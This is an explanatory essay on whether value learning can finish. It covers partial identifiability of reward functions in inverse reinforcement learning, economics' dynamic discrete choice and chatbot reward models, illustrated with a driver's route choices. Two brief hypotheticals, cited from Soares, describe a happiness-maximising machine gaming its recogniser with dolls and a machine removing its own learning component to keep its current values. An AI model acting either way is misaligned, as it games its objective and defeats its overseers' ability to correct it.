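# Partial identifiability of reward functions and whether value learning can ever be finished

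## What value learning is and what it would mean to finish it

Value learning uses what people do, say or choose to work out what they want, so that a machine can act on it. Its most developed branch is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent can take and serves as the formal stand-in for what someone wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects a high total. Chess suits that method because the reward is obvious (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). But Rawat and Rust note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that reinforcement learning gives no guidance on what the reward function should be for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

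### Why learn a reward function at all

A reward function is hard to write by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discussed an older proposal to train a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that maximises recognised happiness. Soares pointed out that the machine would score highest by mass-producing cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. Banning dolls would only lead the machine to another trick, because its goal would still count only outward signs. Soares suggested learning the goal from examples instead, much as programs learn to pick out cats in a video even though nobody can write a rule for doing so. Everyday tasks pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the case of driving, where an expert can show how to balance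 several aims but would struggle to state the exact trade-off.

One could also copy the behaviour without inferring a reward function. That is often enough, but a copy is suited only to the circumstances in which the program learned it. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" in which a program trained by imitation failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of the legs. A program that had recovered a reward function could use it to develop a new crawling gait. Economists, who came to the same problem independently, want reward functions for the same reason. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour is little guide to what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred car owners' preferences and used them to calculate the effects of other tax rates.

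A machine that copies a person can also, at best, only match that person. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* gives this as the main reason to want more than imitation, since a machine that knows what people care about could serve it better than they do themselves. Google Maps is a modest example. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. This is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of.

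### The basic terms, on a drive home

Suppose a navigation app has to learn how one driver, Ines, likes to get home. Each evening she can take the motorway, which takes 20 minutes, or the river road, which takes 30. The *state* is the situation when she leaves the office, including that day's weather and traffic. The *action* is the road she takes. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "river road when it is dry, motorway in the rain". The *reward function* scores each evening's drive. One candidate only subtracts a point per minute, so the motorway scores −20 and the river road −30. Another also adds 15 points for the river view, so the river road scores −15 and beats the motorway by 5.

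A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points tomorrow evening are worth nine today. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total it can be expected to collect, where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

*Regret* is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, measured by the true reward function. If Ines does love the river and the app sends her down the motorway every evening, she loses 5 points each time, and her regret is the discounted sum 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50.

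The app cannot observe which reward function is the true one, so it assigns each candidate a probability. The probabilities it starts with, before any data, are the *prior*. Say the prior gives each of the two candidates one half. The app also needs a model of how Ines's choices relate to her wants. Say she takes the road she prefers on four evenings out of five and the other road by mistake on the fifth. The probability that she takes the river road on a given evening is then 0.8 if she loves the river and 0.2 if she only counts minutes. After one evening on the river road, Bayes' rule, $P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$, raises the probability of the river-loving candidate from 50 to 80 percent. After three such evenings in a row, it is above 98 percent. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*. The four-in-five figure is an assumption about how Ines errs, not something learned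 from the data, and the posterior depends on it.

### From a three-page abstract to everything people value

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998 in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The subject has faced the same difficulty from the start, which is that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with this observation.

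Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began by describing the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and called the existence of this large set "degeneracy". To get a single answer, they chose the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. This rule was a convention and added no evidence about the person. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir recast the problem in Bayesian terms, with a prior and a posterior over reward functions. As Rawat and Rust recount, they showed that the earlier rule gives the most probable reward function under one particular prior, which favours functions with few non-zero rewards, so the rule had contained an assumption about what people want.

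These papers were written with robots and animal behaviour in mind, but other work was more ambitious. *Value learners & wireheading* explains an agent that Daniel Dewey described in 2011. The agent holds a weighted set of utility functions, which score whole histories rather than single steps. It revises the weights as it goes and picks the action with the highest expected utility. There are very different interpretations of what such an agent should learn. Paul Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital, puts two of them at opposite ends of a scale. A narrow learner works out that its user wants to book an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner knows its user's long-term preferences so well that, if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want.

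Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" even exists for many of the questions the ambitious version has to answer, and thinks narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to. Its targets can include "remaining in effective control" of our machines, or coming to understand our own wants better. The argument for the ambitious version is that a sufficiently clever machine will make plans no human would think of, and a list of narrow goals is a poor guide to whether those plans are good. Christiano adds elsewhere that a machine meant to outperform people must know how they make mistakes, which looks hard to learn even from unlimited data.

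The ambitious version of value learning also has to predict many values from a limited sample of behaviour, because humans care about much more than their actions can show, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. De Font-Reaulx thinks a learner can do this because human values have a rational structure that lets it infer some of them from others. If that is right, the shortage of behaviour is less of an obstacle than it looks, though the learner also has to get that structure right.

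### Four senses of "finished"

Whether value learning can end depends on what counts as the end, and people use the word for at least four different conditions:

1. One reward function remains, and the evidence has ruled out all the others.
2. One equivalence class remains: a set of reward functions that this kind of data can never tell apart.
3. The learned policy is good enough for a stated task, with stated confidence.
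4. No evidence the learner could still get would change what it does.

Most people take "learning someone's values" to mean sense 1. Sense 2 is the most a learner can achieve with unlimited data of one kind. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into observations. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ fall in the same class exactly when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. A learner that sees $f(R^*)$, the data produced by the true reward function $R^*$, can settle on any member of the class containing $R^*$, and it can't discover from more data of the same kind that it has picked the wrong one. They call the reward function *partially identifiable* when this class has more than one member.

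Sense 3 drops the demand to know the reward function and asks about consequences. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot to judge for itself when it had seen enough demonstrations $D$. Their condition is

$$P\big(\text{regret}(\pi, R^*) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge \alpha$$

This means that, given the data, the robot's policy has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of losing no more than $\varepsilon$. Someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ and the task, and the probability comes from the robot's own posterior, so it is only as reliable as the robot's model. The choice of task matters most. *What is narrow value learning?* ranks learners by the range of situations in which they give sensible results, from a program that learns what food someone likes to one that learns their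 life goals. When the range is "all possible inputs", sense 3 becomes nearly as demanding as the ambitious project.

In sense 4, learning is finished when no further data within the learner's reach would change its policy. If $\pi_D$ is the policy it follows after data $D$, this means that $\pi_{D \cup D'} = \pi_D$ for every such further body of data $D'$. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives a stopping rule that comes close to this, in which a robot stops asking questions once the burden on the human outweighs the value of the information. The rule falls short of sense 4 because another answer might still have changed the robot's behaviour.

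The drive home shows how much these conditions differ. Under a third candidate reward function, Ines is indifferent to the river but dislikes motorways, so a motorway route loses 15 points. Suppose also that a new road through the town opens, taking 25 minutes and avoiding both the river and the motorway.

| Reward function | Motorway | River road | Town road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only minutes | −20 | −30 | −25 |
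| Likes the river | −20 | −15 | −25 |
| Dislikes motorways | −35 | −30 | −25 |

Before the town road opens, years of evenings have nearly ruled out the minutes-only candidate. The other two both favour the river road by 5 points and predict the same choices, so ten thousand more evenings would not distinguish them. The app has therefore finished in sense 2 but not in sense 1. It has also finished in sense 3 for the current task, because the river road is the best choice under either candidate.

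Then the town road opens, and the same log is no longer good enough. If Ines likes the river she should stay on the river road; if she dislikes motorways she should switch. With the two candidates equally probable, the river road averages −22.5 against −25 for the town road, so the app keeps sending her along the river, with an even chance of costing her 5 points every evening. Whether it has finished in sense 4 depends on what else it can find out. If it can put one question to Ines, her answer might change the route, and learning is still open. If it has only the old log, nothing will ever change the route, and learning is over. **A learner can finish in sense 4 by running out of evidence while it is still quite likely to be wrong.**

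The reverse can also happen. If only the first two candidates are considered, then after just three evenings on the river road the app assigns that road a probability of more than 98 percent, enough to pass a 95 percent test in sense 3. Three evenings on the motorway would then return the odds to even and switch the app's advice to the motorway.

### Acting before the end

A value-learning system has to act before it has finished learning. In the meantime, it acts on *provisional values*, which are a reward function or a weighted set of reward functions. The worry is that learning may never finish, in which case the system will always act on provisional values.

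Shah's essay considers an idealised setting with unlimited computing power and data, where one can ignore practical problems such as using a utility function "before it has converged". Outside that setting, a learner normally has to use values it is still learning. Learning values therefore differs from learning facts, because the learner's current values can influence which values it acquires next. Armstrong (2015) named this problem in the title of a paper, *Motivated Value Selection*.

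The worry could still be false. It is easy to grant that learning never finishes in sense 1, since Russell's 1998 point already implies this for observed behaviour. But Ines's app never finishes in sense 1 either, and this did her no harm while there were only two roads. The worry has force only if learning stays unfinished in sense 3, for the tasks the system really faces. That is much more plausible for a machine entrusted with the long-run future than for one that plans routes.

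The inference from "learning never finishes" to "one estimate governs for good" is weaker still. Some formal work does assume an end. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent acts under uncertainty until some time $t$, after which it knows the true reward function. Other models don't assume that the agent ever learns the true reward function. In the repeated version of IRL studied by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), an agent acts for a human in a series of tasks, receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises the human, and tries to keep the number of surprises low. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a human and an assistant act together over many rounds, and the measure of their performance is their regret over the whole run. Such a learner might never finish, but no single estimate need govern for long, because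 the learner can revise it in the next round.

So the conclusion holds only if the revising stops or the early actions do damage that later revision cannot repair. Soares describes one way the revising could stop. The machine that currently rates animatronic dolls highly might predict that more training data would lower that rating and leave the world with fewer dolls. If it takes whatever action it now rates highest, and it can remove the part of itself that learns, it may do so.

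## Which reward functions the data cannot tell apart

In the drive-home example, two reward functions predicted the same choices, so observing more evenings could not distinguish them. Such a pair is easy to spot among three candidates, but a real learner chooses among infinitely many reward functions, so it needs a way to compute the full set that its data cannot rule out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out this set for the most common kinds of data.

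Their results assume that the learner has the right model of how the person's behaviour depends on the reward function, knows how actions change the world, and has unlimited data. No learner meets all three conditions in practice, so a real learner can justifiably rule out fewer reward functions than these results allow.

### Sorting reward functions by the data they produce

A source of data is a function $f$ from reward functions to observations. Reward functions that $f$ maps to the same observations form an equivalence class, and Skalse and colleagues call the division into these classes the *invariance partition* of $f$.

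The classes are infinite, so nobody can list their members. What one can do is describe the changes that turn one member into another. A source determines the reward function "up to" a set of transformations $T$ when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \iff R_2 = t(R_1) \text{ for some } t \in T$$

The double arrow means that no change in $T$ shows up in the data (right to left) and that every change outside $T$ does (left to right). The second claim guarantees that $T$ is complete, so a learner can stop looking for further ambiguity.

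Sources can also be ranked this way. Source $f$ is no more ambiguous than source $g$ if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. If one can calculate $g$'s data from $f$'s data, then $g$ is at least as ambiguous as $f$, because processing data never adds information about the person.

### Four changes that can leave no trace

Ines now has a slightly longer trip. From the office, A, she can drive straight home for a reward of 1, which ends the trip. Or she can drive to the river, B, for a reward of 0, and then home along the bank for a reward of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the river route is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so it is better than driving straight home, which is worth 1.

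*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

$$R_2 = c \cdot R_1, \quad c > 0$$

Rewards have no natural unit, so doubling them to 2, 0 and 4 doesn't change which route is better. The river route is then worth 3.6, against 2 for the alternative.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for states in which the task is over, and set

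$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. Let $\Phi$ be 10 at $B$ and zero everywhere else.

| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Office straight home | 1 | 1 |
| Office to river | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| River home along the bank | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −8 |

The river route is now worth $9 + 0.9 \times (-8) = 1.8$, exactly as before. Arriving at B adds 9 to the route's value at the office, and leaving B subtracts 9 after discounting. The potential of every later state on any route cancels in the same way, so each complete trip loses exactly $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. If the office also had a potential of 3, both routes would lose 3 points and the gap between them would still be 0.8.

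Under the first reward function, Ines is neutral about the drive out and enjoys the riverbank. Under the second, she loves the drive and hates the riverbank, but puts up with it. Shaping moves reward between a step and the steps that follow it, so we cannot tell from her choices on these roads whether she values the drive to the river for itself or for what it leads to.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 so that engineers could give a learning program extra rewards along the way without changing which behaviour was best. The same theorem means that someone trying to infer rewards from optimal behaviour alone cannot tell the original reward function from the shaped one.

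A much smaller change can be visible in Ines's choices. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every step makes driving straight home worth 0 and the river route worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1$, so she should now go straight home. The river route has more steps, so the 1 is subtracted more often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only where the length of a trip is fixed or otherwise controlled.

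The third change is *redistribution over successor states*. It can alter the reward for each place an action might lead to, as long as the average stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big]$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Suppose the road to the river is closed on half of all evenings, in which case Ines goes home with a reward of 0. Now add 6 points for reaching the river and take away 6 for finding the road closed. The average is still 0. Ines has to choose before she knows about the road, so she makes the same choices whether a closed road leaves her indifferent or ruins her evening. As Skalse and Abate point out, the earlier analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues did not capture this structure, because they did not let the reward depend on where an action leads.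 If it really does not, this ambiguity disappears.

The fourth change, *masking*, lets rewards vary freely on some set of transitions $\mathcal{X}$ and keeps them fixed everywhere else:

$$R_1(s,a,s') = R_2(s,a,s') \quad \text{for all } (s,a,s') \notin \mathcal{X}$$

The most important set is the unreachable transitions. If no road leads from the office to the mountain pass, we can't learn from Ines's trips how much she would like the pass. This doesn't matter until somebody builds a road, and the next section covers such changes to the environment.

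### What each source leaves open

In the example, $d$ is the reward for driving straight home, $o$ for driving out to the river and $b$ for the bank. The true values are $d = 1$, $o = 0$ and $b = 2$. The road to the river is open again every evening.

If Ines behaves optimally, she always takes the river route. From this the learner can conclude only that

$$d < o + 0.9\,b$$

Driving straight home could be worth 1 or −1000. In general, an observer of optimal behaviour cannot detect any change that keeps the same actions optimal. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. $R_2$ fits the behaviour if one can give each state a new value $\Psi(s)$ that satisfies

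$$\Psi(s) \ge \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big)$$

for every state and action, where $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. The two sides must be equal for the actions that were optimal under $R_1$, and for no others. Good actions must attain the new value of the state. Bad actions only have to fall short of it, by any amount.

People do not behave optimally, and the usual model of their mistakes is *Boltzmann rationality*. A Boltzmann-rational person usually takes the better action but errs more often when the options are close:

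$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures reliability, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, Ines takes the river route on 69 percent of evenings. If all her rewards doubled, she would take it on 83 percent. The frequency therefore fixes the size of the gap:

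$$o + 0.9\,b - d = 0.8$$

This equation is far more informative than the inequality, but it still has three unknowns. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves exactly potential shaping and redistribution undetermined, plus the rewards on unreachable transitions if the learner sees only the trips themselves. The behaviour determines the scale of the rewards only if the learner knows $\beta$. If Ines's rewards were doubled and her $\beta$ halved, she would still choose the river on 69 percent of evenings.

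The learner can also ask a person to compare two *trajectories* (courses of events from start to finish) and pick the better one. Redistribution now changes how often she picks each one, because she judges how the evening turned out instead of choosing before she knows whether the road is open. Shaping remains undetectable only if it gives every starting state the same potential. Otherwise, comparing a trip from the office with a trip from the gym would reveal it.

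Comparisons of *fragments*, or pieces of a trajectory, reveal more about the rewards. If Ines compares the drive to the river with no drive at all, her answer gives information about $o$ alone. Noisy answers to enough such questions determine all three rewards. But Ines has to judge the drive apart from everything it leads to, and it is unclear whether people can do that.

The table gives the results for behaviour observed as trajectories and for comparisons with and without noise. "Noisy" means Boltzmann noise with a known $\beta$.

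| Source of data | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Unreachable transitions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Open | Open | Open | Open | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the person goes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Fixed | Open | Open | Open | None |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Fixed | Open if all starting states share one potential | Fixed | Open | None |
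| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, unless the transition is impossible | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | Open | Open if all starting states share one potential | Unresolved | Open | Unresolved |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Open | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, unless the transition is impossible | In some environments, other changes that preserve the order of rewards and keep zero at zero |

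Two entries are unresolved because Skalse and colleagues proved that certain changes to the reward function do not affect noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, but did not prove that their list of such changes is complete.

The rows for behaviour also assume that people discount the future exponentially, as $\gamma^t$ does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) drops that assumption. Evidence from the behavioural sciences favours *hyperbolic* discounting, which in its simplest form gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+t)$. In the paper's example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later gives $-16$, and the benefits one step after that give $30$. In advance, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so the person buys the membership. At the gym door,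 exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person goes home. In general, behaviour under this kind of discounting does not contain enough information to identify even the optimal policy, although the learner's model of the person is exactly right.

### Why mistakes carry information

According to the table, a labeller who makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. The ranking rule above proves half of this, that noisy comparisons contain at least as much information as noiseless ones. Anyone with the noisy data can recover the noiseless data by checking which option wins more than half the time.

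What the noisy ones add is the size of the gap. Write $G$ for the total discounted reward of a trajectory or fragment. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that the person prefers $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ is

$$P(\zeta_1 \preceq \zeta_2) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)} + e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}$$

The logarithm of the odds that Ines prefers $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ is $\beta\,(G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1))$. If she prefers the river evening 69 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the gap in return is 0.8. If she were perfectly reliable, she would prefer the river evening every time whether the gap was 0.8 or 800, so her choices would not reveal its size.

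The difference matters when the outcome is uncertain, because the ranking alone cannot settle whether Ines should set out for the river or drive straight home. Suppose the bank were worth 50 instead of 2. A noiseless labeller would still rank the river evening first, the direct drive second and the closed road last. If the road is again closed half the time, setting out for the river is worth $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$ with the true rewards, so Ines should drive straight home. With the bank at 50, setting out is worth 22.5, so she should go to the river.

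The learner could also learn about sizes from an Ines who makes no mistakes, by asking her to choose between gambles. In one gamble, she gets the river evening if she wins and the closed road if she loses. She is indifferent between this gamble and driving straight home when her chance of winning is about 56 percent. If the bank were worth 50, she would be indifferent at about 2 percent. Skalse and colleagues proved that choices between gambles, even without noise, leave open only scaling, shaping with a shared starting potential, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result on utility, applied to rewards.

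Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a labeller presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the options are. The better option then wins 90% of the time, however much better it is, so the learner can recover only the order of the options from the frequencies. The learner can infer the size of the difference in reward only if mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, and if it knows how much rarer.

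Different plausible models of human error can imply different reward gaps from the same choices. Suppose a person prefers one option 69 percent of the time in a first comparison and 99 percent of the time in a second. The second reward gap is 5.7 times as large as the first if the noise follows the Boltzmann model, but 4.7 times as large if it follows a normal distribution. With data on only these two pairs, both models fit perfectly. Inferring the sizes of reward gaps from choice frequencies therefore requires an assumption about how people err, and "fixed" in the table means fixed given that assumption.

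The assumption of unlimited data is also unrealistic. Learning that someone gives an answer 69 percent of the time and not 70 would require asking them the same question thousands of times, with no change of mood and no memory of earlier answers. Real data sets use similar comparisons in place of the missing repetitions, which requires a further assumption about which comparisons are similar.

### The same limit in economics

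Economists had already found this limit in dynamic discrete choice, a field that studies how to infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when a bus company replaces its engines. John Rust described the problem in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar treated it fully in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard model in economics and the maximum-entropy model in IRL lead to identical equations when both use the same noise scale. The maximum-entropy model is closely related to the Boltzmann model and has the same ambiguity.

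The economists' model explains people's inconsistency by assuming that they always do what is best at that moment but have passing tastes that the observer cannot see. The IRL model instead assumes that people get some reward from being unpredictable. Both models give the same probability to every possible log of states and actions, so we cannot use a log to tell which is right.

Rawat and Rust show where the information runs out. With the noise scale set to 1, choice frequencies reveal

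$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

and therefore only differences between the values of actions in the same state. A state with five actions has five rewards, but its five choice probabilities must add up to one, which leaves only four free numbers. Each state is one number short, and the potential $\Phi(s)$ is that missing number. In Ines's case there are three rewards and one free probability. The two missing numbers are $\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B)$.

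Economists usually deal with this by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. For the bus company, the anchor is replacing the engine, since the price of an engine is known. The data then determine all other rewards. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous".

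Both descriptions hold up in Ines's case. If an economist sets $d$ and $b$ to zero for convenience, the equation above gives $o = 0.8$. This fits her behaviour perfectly, as any other choice of anchors would, which is Kang's point. But it attributes all her enjoyment to the drive out to the river, when all of it comes from the bank. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards and may yield wrong predictions once circumstances change. An economist can look up the price of an engine, but most of what people care about involves no action whose reward can be looked up.

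A reward function that fits perfectly is easy to construct. For any behaviour with this kind of noise, Rawat and Rust set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function amounts to "do whatever the person does", and it reproduces the behaviour exactly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it as the standard representative of its class, because every other reward function that gives the same behaviour is a shaped version of it.

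Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a standard IRL method becomes equivalent to plain imitation if the learner considers only reward functions of this logarithmic form. They also extend the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones, so the limit does not arise only because the examples are small and simple.

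Adversarial IRL is designed to separate the reward from the potential. It trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from a program's, and splits the classifier's score into one part for the reward and another for the potential. Kang's analysis finds that, even when training succeeds completely, the score recovers only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which the economists' method already extracts. The reward remains ambiguous unless it depends only on the state, each action's outcome is certain, the environment is suitably connected and well covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

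### Reward models for chatbots

The most widespread use of comparisons today is in training chatbots. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption about the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

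$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the noisy comparison from above with $\beta = 1$.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that one can therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. If two answers to a request for a poem score 3 and 1, scores of −4 and −6 would fit the data just as well. Potential shaping reduces to these shifts here. Each prompt is a starting state, and since nobody compares answers to different prompts, each starting state can have its own potential.

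The constant matters when someone compares raw scores across prompts, for instance to discard every training example that scores below zero, but not when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, suggests either fixing the constant by convention or interpreting the scores only through the comparisons and rankings they imply.

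For a fixed list of items, the data also determine the Bradley–Terry scores, up to one shared constant, only if chains of comparisons connect every item to every other in both directions. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies this to chatbots, whose training data consist mostly of pairs that occur once. Scores are then comparable only between answers that similar training comparisons connect. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the relative scores of a poem and a recipe come from how the reward model generalises.

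The examples so far assume one person with one reward function. Chatbot data come from many people, and pooling them also hides how their preferences differ. Suppose half of the labellers rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50 to 50. The same splits occur in a second group where all six possible rankings are equally common, and in a third that likes all the answers equally and picks at random. The reward model gives all three answers the same score in each case, so its scores don't show whether the labellers disagree or have no preference.

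*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that when labellers differ, pairwise choices cannot identify how preferences are distributed among them. To identify that distribution, the learner needs rankings of at least three answers. In the example, a three-way ranking would reveal the division at once, because nobody in the first group ranks Y first.

A single person can also have conflicting objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let labellers say that two options are incomparable, for example because one is safer and the other faster. Other methods discard these answers, but theirs uses them to infer a separate score for each objective, assuming the number of objectives is known. In their model, the probability of a clear preference depends on the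 sum of the differences between the options' scores, and the probability of "incomparable" depends on how much those differences vary across objectives.

With one objective, the data determine the reward up to the usual constant. With two, the learner cannot tell which objective is which, and it can measure how strongly they conflict only relative to how readily the person calls options incomparable, much as it could not separate scale from reliability earlier. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data. For example, an option that is 3 points better on safety, equal on speed and 3 points worse on comfort produces the same answers as one that is 1.73 points better on the first two and 3.46 worse on the third, because the sum and the spread are the same. The data still determine the sum of the objectives, so this ambiguity does not affect a system that maximises the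 sum. A system meant to offer its user a choice of trade-offs has less information to work with, and beyond three objectives Drago and colleagues' guarantees about those trade-offs become vacuous.

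## Whether the remaining ambiguity matters, and which data reduce it

An app can choose the right road home for Ines even if it can't determine whether she enjoys the drive or the riverbank, though the same ambiguity might cause harm in other situations. Someone who wants to use a learned reward function therefore needs to know only whether the candidates that still fit the data would lead to different results, not which one is true.

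### A test for harmless ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues state this as a test. They treat the intended use as a function $g$, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the user wants from it, such as the best route. With the data source again written as $f$, the ambiguity is harmless when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2$$

A use passes the test only if all reward functions that fit the same data give the same result. The *ambiguity tolerance* of a use is how much about the reward function can stay undecided without changing that result. The test needs no prior, but it is strict, because the use fails if even one reward function that fits the data gives a different result, however far-fetched that function is.

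A data source can pass the test for one use and fail it for another. The frequency of Ines's trips shows that the river route is worth 0.8 more to her than driving straight home, which is all a route planner needs. But suppose the city can protect either the road to the river or the riverbank from development, and wants to know which drivers enjoy. The same frequencies fit a driver who loves the road and hates the bank, so they fail the test for this use.

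Even a route planner may need to rank the routes below the best one, because learning programs often fail to reach the best policy and must then choose among the others. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the ranking of all policies. Optimal behaviour is guaranteed to determine only the top of the ranking, except in an environment with one state and two actions. For example, if Ines takes the river road every evening, an app cannot tell from this which route she would prefer when the river road is unavailable.

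### Using the reward where it was learned

If the environment stays the same, most data sources determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues list optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour, noisy comparisons of trajectories or fragments, and trajectories labelled with their total reward. These suffice because changes to the reward don't matter for this purpose if they keep the same actions optimal. Most of the sources leave open only scaling, shaping, redistribution and changes to unreachable transitions, which all meet that condition.

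Optimal behaviour passes the test only if the person sometimes takes every optimal action. Otherwise an action she never takes might be as good as the one she takes, and the observer cannot rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that function, so it fits any record of behaviour and cannot be used to choose between actions.

Noiseless comparisons can be insufficient even in the environment where they were collected, because a ranking does not settle choices with uncertain outcomes, as the closed road example showed. If every action had a certain outcome, the ranking would be enough, because Ines could pick the evening she ranks highest.

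### Why the test fails in new environments

Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance, and the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Two reward functions are possible:

| Reward function | First outcome | Second outcome | Average at 50/50 | Average at 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $R_2$ | 11 | −9 | 1 | −7 |

At even odds, $R_1$ and $R_2$ both make the action worth 1, so a person acts the same way under either. If the chances become 10 and 90 percent, the action is still worth taking under $R_1$ but not under $R_2$. No amount of behaviour observed at even odds could show which reward function is right.

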